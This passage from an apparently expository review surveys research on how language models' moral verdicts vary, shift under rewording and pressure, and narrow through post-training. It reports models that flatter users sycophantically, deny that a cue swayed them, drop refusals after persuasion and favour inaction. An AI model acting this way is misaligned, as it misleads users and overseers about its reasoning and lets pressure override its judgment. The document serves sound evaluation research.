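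On the log-odds scale, scenarios account for about 30% of the variation and respondents' general willingness for about 6%. The model treats the other 64% as random. Some of it may be real hesitation, but it also includes settled differences in priorities, as when one person would break the law for a parent but never kill and another would do the reverse. Because each respondent saw each scenario only once, the data can't separate the two.

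### Is a near-even verdict a defect?

Libert and colleagues regard a verdict rate near 0.5 as a failure of decisiveness. They tested nine models as agents in three simulated jobs. In one, an agent that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak. Its instructions tell it to wait for a legal review, but signs suggest the leak will do harm unless it acts at once. They ran each ambiguous version of the task 100 times. An agent that intervenes in about 50 of these runs treats indistinguishable situations in opposite ways, and nobody can predict what it will do next time.

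*Who Gets the Kidney?* treats a lack of variation in a system's answers as the defect. It argues that always giving the same answer hides reasonable disagreement, makes one option look authoritative and leaves people less able to contest it.

Each side has a point about sampling. If people voted 60 to 40 on which of two patients should get a kidney, and a hospital used a model that chose at random in that proportion, two identical cases would get opposite decisions 48% of the time. A model that split 97 to 3 would do this only 6% of the time, but it would almost always deny the kidney to the kind of patient whom 40% of people would have chosen.

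The conflict is smaller than it first appears because Libert and colleagues don't penalize an agent for declining to act. They count an agent that consistently waits for human input as decisive. By the same reasoning, a model that always answers "Flip a coin" to a particular kidney choice would be decisive in their sense but indecisive in the kidney study's. The two views really conflict only when a model cannot decline and its answer varies from run to run.

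Some near-even verdict rates are easier to defend than others. In the chemical task, the potential harm rises over five levels, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. Suppose one agent never intervenes at the lowest level, does so half the time at the middle level and always does at the highest, while another intervenes half the time at every level. Their rates match at the middle level, but the first agent seems to have reached a threshold there, while the second isn't responding to the harm. Libert and colleagues separately require monotonicity, which means that the verdict rate should move in only one direction as the stakes rise. A flat rate meets this requirement, so a researcher would also have to check that the rate changes.

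Decisiveness is also weak evidence that a model has a settled view. Sauter and Schirmer found that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were rarely close to evenly split in the base scenarios but often reversed their verdicts when the text added consequences or emotional detail.

Snoswell and colleagues propose assessing whether verdicts are reasonable and consistent, and whether the reasoning behind them is good, instead of matching them to a reference answer. This avoids treating the majority as correct. It would also catch the coin-flipper in clear cases, where half its answers would be unreasonable. But somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable, and people who disagree about euthanasia may also disagree about whether the opposing view is reasonable. If both answers to a dilemma are acceptable, models that split 97 to 3, 60 to 40 or 50 to 50 all pass, so the test cannot be used to determine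 how confident a model should be.

A system could also report how much people disagree instead of varying its own answers to match. *Who Gets the Kidney?* recommends that decision-support tools show several plausible recommendations with calibrated frequencies, and give users a meaningful way to defer the decision. Such a tool might tell a transplant committee, every time it is asked, that about 60% of people would choose the first patient. Researchers could check this factual claim against a new survey, but the committee would still have to decide who gets the kidney.

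## Testing whether the doubt survives rewording and pressure

A model is stable if its verdict and degree of doubt stay the same when only irrelevant features of a case change, so a test has to track both. Suppose a model advises, with probability 0.55, that a nurse report a colleague who steals painkillers, and a rewording lowers this to 0.45. The verdict flips, but the doubt hardly changes. If the rewording instead lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.55, the entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.99 bits, but the favored verdict stays the same, so a flip rate (the share of cases in which a change to the prompt reverses the verdict) misses the change. Entropy would miss a move from 0.9 to 0.1 because it doesn't show which verdict is favored, so it is safest to record the probabilities themselves.

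Even stable doubt should shift if the prompt adds that a patient went without pain relief because of the thefts, or presents a good argument that the model had not considered. The tester therefore has to decide in advance which changes to the prompt should affect the model's doubt.

### Which changes are irrelevant?

The order of the options, their labels and the phrasing of the question clearly shouldn't matter, and the six question forms of the MoralChoice survey already test whether they do. New facts about consequences or relationships, like those Sauter and Schirmer added, can matter. Other changes are harder to classify. A first-person account comes from an interested party, so a reader might reasonably trust it less than a neutral report of the same events. A narrator who adds that all her friends think she overreacted gives weak evidence that she did, because her friends may know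 things she left out.

In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 add irrelevant details to short moral cases, then tried to check that the details really were irrelevant. They kept an edited case only if its moral content, measured with a dictionary of morally loaded words, had been diluted. Two experts also examined 30 cases and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. The dictionary is a weak filter by itself because a morally relevant detail, such as "the gun was loaded", may contain no moral vocabulary.

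Human checks have limits too. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, two reviewers read 100 edited dilemmas and judged that all preserved the central conflict. But one reviewer flagged unintended changes in 19 dilemmas and the other in 8, and the figures imply that they flagged only one dilemma in common.

### Rewording everyday conflicts

The fragility study used 2,939 posts from January to March 2025 on r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask readers who was in the wrong. Four models, run at a temperature of 0.4, classified each conflict as the fault of the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or as needing more information.

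Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote each post in eleven ways. Three surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail, or added one, such as a remark about the weather. Two point-of-view edits retold the story in the first or third person without the forum's slang. Six persuasion edits added or replaced a sentence to push the blame one way, for instance by having the narrator claim that everyone supported her. The study compared each of the resulting 129,156 verdicts with the same model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post.

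| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion | Three runs on the original not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

The paper treats the last column as a noise floor and concludes that surface edits change verdicts little more than noise does. This comparison overstates the noise, which makes the models look more stable than they are. Each edited post got one run, while the last column counts any disagreement among three runs. With two possible verdicts, a single new run differs from the majority of three only a third to two thirds as often as three runs disagree among themselves. For GPT-4.1, noise alone would flip between 1.3% and 2.6% of verdicts, well below the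 7.3% for surface edits. Only DeepSeek's surface rate falls within the range that noise could explain, which for that model is 4.5% to 8.9%.

Retelling a story in the third person flipped 27.3% of verdicts, and the neutral first-person version flipped 21.3%. But the retold stories also came with different instructions and answer labels, so the narrator's voice may not have caused all of these flips.

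Some of the persuasion edits backfired. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models first found no one at fault. After an edit replaced his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three models found him at fault. Across all the posts, such self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, while reports that other people blamed the narrator raised it by 4.3 points. The models seem to treat self-criticism as honest and self-defense as suspicious, as many people do.

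Changes to the task had larger effects. On 100 original posts, 22.8% of verdicts changed when the models were asked to explain before giving a verdict, and 22.5% changed when the same instructions were moved into the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. When the list of verdicts was dropped and the models could reply freely, 55.0% changed. Sorting errors probably inflate the 55.0% figure, because the model that sorted the free replies into verdicts agreed with one human rater on only 48% of a validation sample and with another on only 56%.

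The paper ranks these protocol changes above every other cause of flips, but it tested them on a sample in which each of the four blame verdicts made up a quarter of the posts. In the full dataset, more than half of the original verdicts blamed only the other party, and those verdicts flip least often. The sample therefore has a larger share of verdicts that flip easily, so its flip rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Four models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts across protocols.

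### Does entropy predict which verdicts will flip?

To test whether doubt predicts fragility, the fragility study drew 15 verdicts per model on each of 200 original posts. It calculated entropy from 14 of them and counted how often verdicts on edited versions of the post differed from the 15th. Had the 15th been included in the entropy calculation, an unusual draw would have raised both the entropy and the number of flips. The correlations given earlier, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, come from this procedure. The higher range in the paper's abstract, 0.37 to 0.71, is a different figure.

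Entropy in this test runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means an even spread over all five verdicts. Depending on the model, the fitted curves predict that 15% to 25% of edits will flip the verdict at an entropy of 0.05, and 35% to 55% at 0.4.

Entropy therefore helps identify close cases, but it accounts for only about 5% to 24% of the variation in flip rates (the squared correlations). Low entropy doesn't guarantee that a verdict will survive rewording.

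Sampling at a temperature of 0.4 may have weakened the relationship, since low temperatures favor the most likely answer and make doubt harder to detect. With two single-token verdicts, a model that splits 80 to 20 at temperature 1 would give fifteen identical answers about 63% of the time at 0.4.

### Stable considerations behind unstable verdicts

Kilov and colleagues report a more reassuring result. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then asked again after adding irrelevant details, an emotional story before the case, or an unrelated chat history. The number of features often changed, but their content stayed similar. The researchers measured similarity by comparing numerical representations of the text's meaning, and the scores stayed above the threshold they had set.

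The two results are compatible. A model can identify the same broken promise and the same hurt feelings every time but weigh them differently, and in a close case the weighting determines the verdict. The similarity score could also miss small differences that matter. Stable lists are evidence that noise doesn't stop a model from identifying the relevant moral considerations, but they can't establish that its doubt is stable.

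### Changing the language

If translating a dilemma changes a model's verdict, the model may have read the story differently or reasoned about it differently. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated these possibilities by testing nine models on all four combinations of an English or Chinese story with English or Chinese reasoning. They used 847 posts from r/AmItheAsshole and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese benchmark.

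On the Reddit posts, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of verdicts against the narrator by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for changing the story language. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas were almost the same. Reasoning in Chinese tended to make the models more lenient. Their ranking of considerations such as harm, loyalty and equality changed much less, with an average correlation of 0.88 between language conditions.

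Most of the instability does not show up in the averages. The share of individual verdicts that flipped reached 16.2% for GLM-4.6, 19.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 36.5% for Ernie 4.5. Changing the story language flipped about as many verdicts as changing the reasoning language, and for some models more. The story-language flips must therefore have gone in both directions and largely canceled out, while the reasoning-language flips tended to go in one direction.

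Li and colleagues ran each condition once at temperature 0. Translating a story also rewords it, so ordinary sensitivity to wording could explain some of the flips. A paraphrase in the original language would have been a useful control. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) also found systematic differences between languages and concluded that translation alone could not explain them.

### Agreement with the user

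The fragility study cites earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, in which models shown each side of a Reddit conflict in turn affirmed both sides in nearly half of cases. This tendency to agree with the user, called sycophancy, can also look like doubt. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent judgments of actions and opinions with their replies to the user concerned. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, moved towards agreement or towards taking no position in their replies. A model may therefore give a noncommittal reply to avoid criticizing someone rather than because it finds the case hard.

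In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, which of two groups of 1 to 10 people to save. To measure pressure in both directions, they added a cue favoring one group and, in a separate run, the matching cue for the other. The cues included "I personally would prefer to save" the favored group, an appeal to the user's happiness, and three examples of choosing the favored group even when it was smaller. They repeated the procedure with a benchmark on social bias and another on everyday dilemmas.

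A cue shifted the rate of choosing an option by an average of 15.0 percentage points in the rescue task, 17.7 in the bias benchmark and 12.3 in the everyday dilemmas. Rerunning the original prompts changed the rates by only 1.1, 1.7 and 2.5 points, so sampling noise can't explain the shifts.

A model that split evenly without cues could still be easier to push in one direction than the other. In 44% of the rescue-task conditions that looked neutral at the start, pressure in one direction had a significantly larger effect than pressure in the other. About 18% of the significant effects in that task went against the cue. For example, DeepSeek normally saved six old people over five young ones, but when a cue urged it to save the old, it chose the young in six of eight runs.

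Asking a model whether the cue had influenced it was not a reliable check. In 78% of the trials from significant backfires, the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected its choice.

Reasoning before answering reduced the effect of the user's preferences, emotional appeals and role-play by an average of 65% in the rescue task, but more than tripled the effect of the three examples. Blandfort and colleagues found that models often treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule they were supposed to follow. This is closer to following instructions than to changing a moral view.

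Assigned personas raise the same difficulty. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), giving GPT-4o a progressive persona reversed its preference about the social status of the people at risk. The persona instruction asks the model to imitate a progressive, so the reversal doesn't show that the model's own verdict was uncertain. The reversal still matters to a developer who plans to deploy the model with a persona, because users will receive that persona's verdicts.

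Repeating an instruction can also reduce measured doubt. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly told a 7-billion-parameter model to make its answers unbiased or non-toxic. The model's uncertainty fell over successive rounds, although the instructions contained no new facts about the questions. The tests covered stereotypes and toxic language rather than dilemmas, so repeated instructions might not have the same effect on a contested case.

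### Arguments, attribution and numbers

An argument can give a model a reason to change its verdict, so a change is not necessarily a failure. *Beyond Sycophancy* varied how far the argument's conclusion lay from the model's first answer on a seven-point scale. The models' average ratings moved 30% to 50% of the way towards conclusions one or two points away, but 7% to 24% of the way towards those four or more points away. Adjusting for each argument's persuasiveness, as rated by another model, made little difference. The pattern could reflect reasonable caution about distant views or a bias against them, since a distant conclusion isn't necessarily wrong.

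A second experiment removed the argument. The prompt presented a position that the model had not favored and attributed it to one of three sources. GPT-4o then rated that position as more probable than its original favorite in 91% of trials when the source was its own previous answer, 44% when it was the user and 17% when it was another AI system. Since the position was the same and came with no reasons, the differences are evidence of suggestibility. Newer models were less affected. When the position was attributed to the model's own previous answer, the rate was 12% for GPT-5.4 and 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

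The models kept some of their adopted positions even after a counterargument for the original answer. Seven of the eight models each kept between 26% and 47% of these positions, and Qwen 2.5 kept 86%.

The paper also tested each model in a discussion with three copies of itself, which argued for assigned positions. Five larger models became more confident in their first answers even when two of the three copies disagreed. When all three disagreed, GPT-5.4's probability for its first answer fell by 0.38, about as much as for the two small models, Phi-4 (0.36) and Qwen 2.5 (0.39). The probabilities for the other four larger models fell less. Three opponents also supplied three opposing arguments, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of opponents from the effect of their arguments.

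### Ten rounds of persuasion

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested longer conversations in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. For ten rounds, two models debated or one tried to persuade the other. The researchers asked for a choice between two opposing statements before and after the conversation.

| Model | Changed after debate | Changed after persuasion with information | Changed after appeals to elites |
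|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 64.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 15.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 42.2% |

The percentages combine 30 moral dilemmas with 30 safety queries, such as requests that one model accepted and another refused, so the table doesn't show how often moral verdicts alone changed. A changed answer to a safety query may mean that the model agreed to help with something harmful.

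The comparison between techniques is more informative. Claude changed its answer almost twice as often after receiving information as after appeals to elites, as expected if it gave some weight to reasons. The gap was proportionally much smaller for GPT-5, and GPT-OSS-120B changed its answer equally often under both techniques. But the persuading model could choose its own words over ten rounds, so its appeals to elites may also have included good arguments.

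Some of the difference between models may also come from where they started, since a small shift is enough to change the side of a model that starts near the middle. On a scale of agreement from 0 to 100, debate moved GPT-5 an average of 29 points away from its initial side and Claude 19 points. GPT-5 moved about one and a half times as far but changed its binary answer more than twice as often.

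For both GPT-5 and Claude, most of the change in stated answers came early in the conversation, while changes in the actions they chose kept growing as it continued. A test that stops after two rounds could therefore underestimate how much a model's behavior will shift.

### A test protocol

These studies suggest a protocol that a tester can run on any contested dilemma. The table applies it to the nurse who discovers that a colleague is stealing painkillers. The numbers are invented. Each represents the probability that the model answers "report", as estimated from 200 samples at temperature 1, each in a fresh conversation.

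| Test | Erratic model | Suggestible model | Model that responds to reasons | Rigid model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Baseline repeated | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Irrelevant edits: order, labels, paraphrase, weather (range) | 0.31–0.84 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.55–0.63 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Relevant fact: a patient went without pain relief | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
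| Relevant fact: the colleague has already confessed to the manager | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| User hopes the answer is "report" | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| User hopes the answer is "don't report" | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.96 |

The baseline can't distinguish the first three models, which all show 0.97 bits of doubt. Repeating the baseline measures sampling noise. At a probability of 0.6, two batches of 200 samples will differ by up to about 0.10 in 95% of cases. With 50 samples per batch, that range grows to about 0.19, which would hide many real effects.

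The irrelevant edits set a second, usually higher threshold. They move the erratic model by as much as 0.29, so a shift of 0.17 after the user expresses a hope is no evidence that the model is deferring to the user. The suggestible model handles the irrelevant edits easily. It fails only in the last two rows, where the user's hope moves the answer to 0.91 or 0.22 without adding a reason. At 0.91, the measured doubt falls to 0.44 bits.

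The tester should apply pressure in both directions, because pressure in only one can mislead. A model that already leans towards "report" may have little room to move further that way, and a model that moves against the pressure can look independent when it is reacting to it. The tester should present the two shifts separately, since they could cancel out when averaged and hide a strong effect.

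A model that responds to reasons shifts its answer in the expected direction after each relevant fact and hardly at all when the user expresses a hope. People who don't know the model's answers should agree on the expected directions beforehand, because otherwise a tester can justify any shift afterwards.

The rigid model is harder to assess, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. The confession lowers the third model's log-odds by 1.3. That change would take the rigid model's probability from 0.97 to 0.90, but it drops only to 0.96. The response is weak even in log-odds, and the tester could try stronger facts before concluding that the model does not respond to new facts.

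An argument can move a model through its reasoning or through the pressure it applies, so the tester needs controls to separate the two. The tester can present a good argument and an equally long bad one for the same conclusion, each with and without a statement that the user agrees with it. The bad argument should be one that people on both sides of the dilemma would reject, for instance because it relies on a false statement about the case. If only the good argument moves the model, and the user's agreement adds little, the model seems to be updating reasonably. If the bad argument also moves it, the model is suggestible. For long conversations, the tester can run ten rounds on an unrelated subject to measure how much the model drifts without persuasion.

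The direction of the flips across many dilemmas helps to separate noise from a consistent effect. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses an exact form of McNemar's test, which compares the number of changes in each direction. Suppose a user's stated view changes 24 verdicts out of 100. An even split, with 12 moving towards the view and 12 away from it, would show no sign of a consistent effect, but if 18 moved towards it and 6 away, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time.

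The test counts only cases in which the model gives a definite verdict both times. A study of moral uncertainty should count the other cases separately, because a model that switches from a verdict to "it depends" whenever the user disagrees has changed how much doubt it expresses.

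## How post-training narrows a model's moral judgments

Post-training on people's ratings can turn a small majority among the raters into near-certainty in the model. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, calculated the size of this effect if the training fully succeeds.

### Preference training in three steps

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), begins with raters picking which of two replies to the same prompt they prefer. Suppose a man asks whether to report his father's tax fraud. Reply A tells him to report it and reply B tells him not to.

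The developer then trains a reward model, a network that gives each reply a score r. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, which this step uses, the chance that a rater prefers A depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If a share p of raters prefers A, the scores fit the ratings best when this probability equals p, which happens when

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

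The gap between the scores is 1.39 for an 80 to 20 split and 0.20 for a 55 to 45 split. The scores still preserve the size of the minority at this stage, since both splits can be recovered from them.

Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce replies with high scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training maximizes

average score − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the trained model's distribution over replies, π₀ is the starting model's, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the higher-scoring reply, even if the difference in scores were tiny. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model but in theory has the same optimum.

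### How a majority becomes a near-certainty

With only two replies, the optimum takes a few lines to derive. Let q be the probability that the trained model gives reply A, q₀ the probability that the starting model gives it, and d the gap between the scores. Apart from a constant, the quantity to maximize is

q · d − β [ q ln(q/q₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)) ]

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

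ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(q₀/(1 − q₀)) + d/β

The gap d is the log-odds of the raters' preference, ln(p/(1 − p)). The trained model's log-odds are therefore the starting model's log-odds plus the raters' log-odds divided by β. If β is 0.1, the raters' preference counts ten times over. In terms of odds:

q/(1 − q) = q₀/(1 − q₀) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

This is equivalent to the result that Slocum and colleagues prove, which is that the optimal policy weights each reply by its starting probability times its approval share raised to the power 1/β. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so the power lies between 10 and 100. If the starting model is evenly split, the trained model gives reply A with these probabilities:

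| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At β = 0.1, an 80 to 20 split becomes odds of 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. A 55 to 45 split becomes odds of about 7.4 to one, which lowers the entropy from 0.99 to 0.53 bits. A near-even split can therefore leave some visible uncertainty at β = 0.1, but almost none at β = 0.01.

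The starting model matters most when the raters are nearly evenly split. If it already gives A a probability of 0.55, matching the raters, training at β = 0.1 raises this to 0.90, because training counts the majority's preference a second time. If it gives A only 0.1, training raises this to about 0.45, so the majority's answer is still the less likely one. With an 80 to 20 split, starting at 0.1 makes hardly any difference, and A ends above 0.9999.

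### Where real training departs from the formula

The derivation assumes that the reward model fits the raters' split exactly, that the language model can assign any probability to any reply, and that training continues until it reaches the optimum. Real training stops after a limited number of updates, and an update made for one prompt also changes the replies to other prompts. For either reason, the trained model's replies can be more varied than the formula predicts.

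Scherrer and colleagues found an average entropy of 0.7 bits for seven larger models in ambiguous scenarios. For a model that starts evenly split between the two answers, with β = 0.1, the formula would produce about that much entropy if raters had divided 54 to 46. Raters could well be that evenly divided on such scenarios, so the survey neither confirms nor refutes the formula. A proper test would need the raters' votes and the value of β for each model.

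Raters also judge replies on qualities other than the moral verdict, such as clarity and warmth. Suppose 80% of raters agree with reply A's verdict, but half of all choices depend on these other qualities, which favor A and B equally often. Then 65% of choices go to A, and at β = 0.1 the model still gives A with a probability of 99.8%. The model would remain very uncertain only if unrelated preferences decided nearly all of the choices.

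Some departures from the formula make the narrowing worse. If the data contain only one rating for each pair of replies, every pair looks unanimous, and the reward model can learn that raters disagree only by comparing similar pairs. A model that memorized the individual ratings would become more certain than the formula predicts.

Whether amplifying the majority is a fault depends on why the raters disagree. Slocum and colleagues trained some of their models on a preference dataset with a 37% disagreement rate between raters, and cite work that attributes much of this disagreement to random noise. If two raters disagree on 37% of pairs and every pair is equally contested, the majority on each pair is about 76%, which the formula turns into more than 99.99% at β = 0.1. This corrects mistakes, as a majority vote would, when the minority misread a reply, but it removes a moral view when the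 minority thinks that a son should not report his father. The developer can't tell from the ratings alone which kind of disagreement produced them.

Experiments by Slocum and colleagues are consistent with the direction the theory predicts. The researchers applied DPO with β = 0.1 to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that already had some training on example conversations. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, DPO made the model's probabilities less calibrated. The benchmark questions have correct answers, so the result doesn't show how well the probabilities match the split of opinion in a divided public. The narrowing also affected details that few raters could have had strong opinions about. When asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, a DPO model named the doctor Amelia in both samples the paper prints.

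### Base and post-trained models on questions of value

Some of the earlier evidence came from opinion surveys, which record how real populations divide. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) cite a 2024 paper led by Taylor Sorensen as finding that base models reflect the values of people in different countries better than post-trained models do. They suggest that post-training may collapse the base model's variety of views.

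An experiment by Mahbub and colleagues supports the idea that language models learn how groups differ before post-training. They had a base model, Llama 3.1 70B, work out which answers to survey questions fit together for a given country, without human labels. They then gave these answers as examples to the chat version and asked it to predict that country's most common answer to other questions. It was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples came from actual survey data, and did much worse without examples. So the chat version could still use information about a group's views. But a model can predict the most common answer without estimating how many people would answer differently.

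A developer may post-train a model with example replies, several rounds of ratings and safety training, so comparing the released model with its base can't show which of these caused a difference. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) therefore post-trained models themselves, deliberately pushing them towards one side of a disagreement and testing them at intervals.

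### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers, which express opposite ends of one of six cultural values, such as individualism or deference to authority. In one question, the choice is between defending your view when you disagree with a team leader and deferring to the leader's experience. GPT-4 wrote the questions and research students reviewed them.

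For each of the six values, the researchers trained one copy of the model towards each end of the value, which makes twelve runs per model. They used 1,417 questions for training and kept 1,536 for testing, including every question about work and family. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce a given answer. They also applied DPO to GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF to Llama 3.1.

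They tested three things at each stage:

- Default behavior: which answer the model favors when the prompt mentions no perspective.
- Steerability: whether the model gives the answer that fits a perspective when told to adopt it, for both ends of the value.
- Recognition: whether the model can identify which answer expresses a given perspective, again for both ends.

Under supervised fine-tuning, the models came to favor the trained side on nearly all test questions early in the first pass through the data. This happened with both ends of all six values, even when the model had initially leaned the other way. The effect was about as strong for work and family as for the topics used in training, so a model trained to defer to teachers, for example, would also tend to defer to bosses. The training used only multiple-choice questions, but the models' answers in their own words, as rated by another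 language model, also moved toward the trained side.

Some narrowing was inevitable, because supervised fine-tuning on a single answer rewards assigning that answer a probability of 1. The spread to new topics and free-form replies is more informative, because it suggests that the training affected a general value and not just the particular answers.

The models also became less steerable. At first they could answer from either side on request, but with further training they increasingly chose the trained side regardless of the instruction. In the DPO and RLHF runs, a weaker penalty for diverging from the starting model reduced steerability more after the same number of training steps. Slocum and colleagues' formula predicts stronger defaults under a weaker penalty, but not that a model will stop following an explicit instruction.

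A model might fail such an instruction because it can no longer identify what the other side would choose, or because it can but still gives its usual answer. The results suggest that the first explanation is mostly right. Recognition fell at a similar rate to steerability, and steering rarely worked on questions where a model failed the recognition test. The loss was reversible in the final Llama models, where brief training on recognition questions raised both measures from near zero to above 90% and left the default largely unchanged. A model can therefore have a one-sided default and still be able to represent the other side.

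The answer format affected how severe the loss looked. Some models that no longer chose the opposing answer from a list could still argue for it in their own words, although further training weakened this ability too. The multiple-choice scores also became less reliable during training. At the start, the letters A and B together had 91% to 95% of the next-token probability. In most RLHF settings this fell below 40%, so the scores compared two options the model was unlikely to write.

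The measure of default behavior counts the questions on which the trained side is more likely, so it does not show how much doubt remains. A model that gives that side a probability of 0.51 every time gets the same score as one that gives it 0.99. The experiments also do not test Slocum and colleagues' calculation for a 55 to 45 split. Dierking and colleagues simulated disagreement in some RLHF runs by reversing the preferred answer on 25% or 45% of the training questions, but each question still had only one preferred answer. They also ran each configuration only once, so the effect sizes could differ in a repeat.

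CDEval's questions are about cultural values, and some, such as whether to plan a trip in detail, have little to do with morality. A researcher could apply the same design to ethical theories by training one copy of a model on utilitarian answers to medical dilemmas and another on deontological answers, then testing both on promises, theft and family conflicts. If the cultural results carried over, the utilitarian copy would favor utilitarian answers on the new topics and gradually lose the ability to tell what a deontologist would choose. Losing that ability would matter for a system like AMULED, which relies on one language model to judge each action from five ethical standpoints.

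### Entropy collapse in reasoning models

Developers also train models on problems with known solutions, where a program, rather than a rater, checks the answer. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, studied this method by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Unless they took steps to prevent it, the model's entropy fell rapidly to a low level, which is known as entropy collapse.

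The model also became more overconfident. Before training, it generally gave higher probabilities to its correct solutions than to its incorrect ones. After training, both probabilities were higher and the gap between them was smaller, so the model's confidence was a worse guide to whether a solution was right.

Jin and colleagues also added a term to the training objective that either rewarded or penalized entropy. The model was most overconfident when they penalized entropy, less overconfident without the term, and even less so as they increased the reward. This is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated models, because the researchers varied the term themselves. But they tested four settings of one model, and they claim only a potential correlation.

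When the researchers kept entropy near its original level, accuracy on a competition mathematics benchmark continued to improve and ended higher than in the run where entropy collapsed.

These results all come from tasks with answer keys, and a dilemma such as whether to report your father has none. The study also averages entropy over the tokens of a long solution, so the figure includes uncertainty about method and wording. A model could write more uniform reasoning about a dilemma and still reach different verdicts.

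The study does give a reason to check moral answers after such training, because entropy also fell on prompts outside mathematics, though by less. Less varied training sets usually produced lower entropy, so a developer who trained on only a few types of dilemma might see the same effect. Results from mathematics problems can't show how large either effect would be on moral verdicts.

### Inaction and the answer "no"

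Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared language models' moral choices with people's and looked for the source of the differences. Dolan (2025) describes their four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the first, 285 people in the United States and GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct responded to 13 moral dilemmas and 9 cooperation problems. The dilemmas included ones about assisted suicide and exposing unethical practices at work.

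The models favored doing nothing more strongly than people did, even when acting would help more people, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. The models also tended to answer "no" whichever way the question was phrased. If a nurse asks, "Should I report my colleague?" and later, "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", a model that says no both times has given contradictory advice. Swapping which choice corresponded to "yes" shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

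Both biases persisted when the researchers reworded the dilemmas and compared the models with 474 new participants. The models also showed both biases in everyday conflicts adapted from r/AmItheAsshole, such as whether to help a roommate, but the human participants showed neither.

To trace the cause, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, while the pretrained version and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, showed neither. The biases therefore probably come from something about chatbot tuning, not from fine-tuning in general. But the comparison covers only one model family, and it can't separate the effects of the example replies, the ratings and the safety training used in chatbot tuning. Maier told Dolan that efforts to align the model for chatbot use had induced the biases, but the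 claim in the paper's abstract is more cautious.

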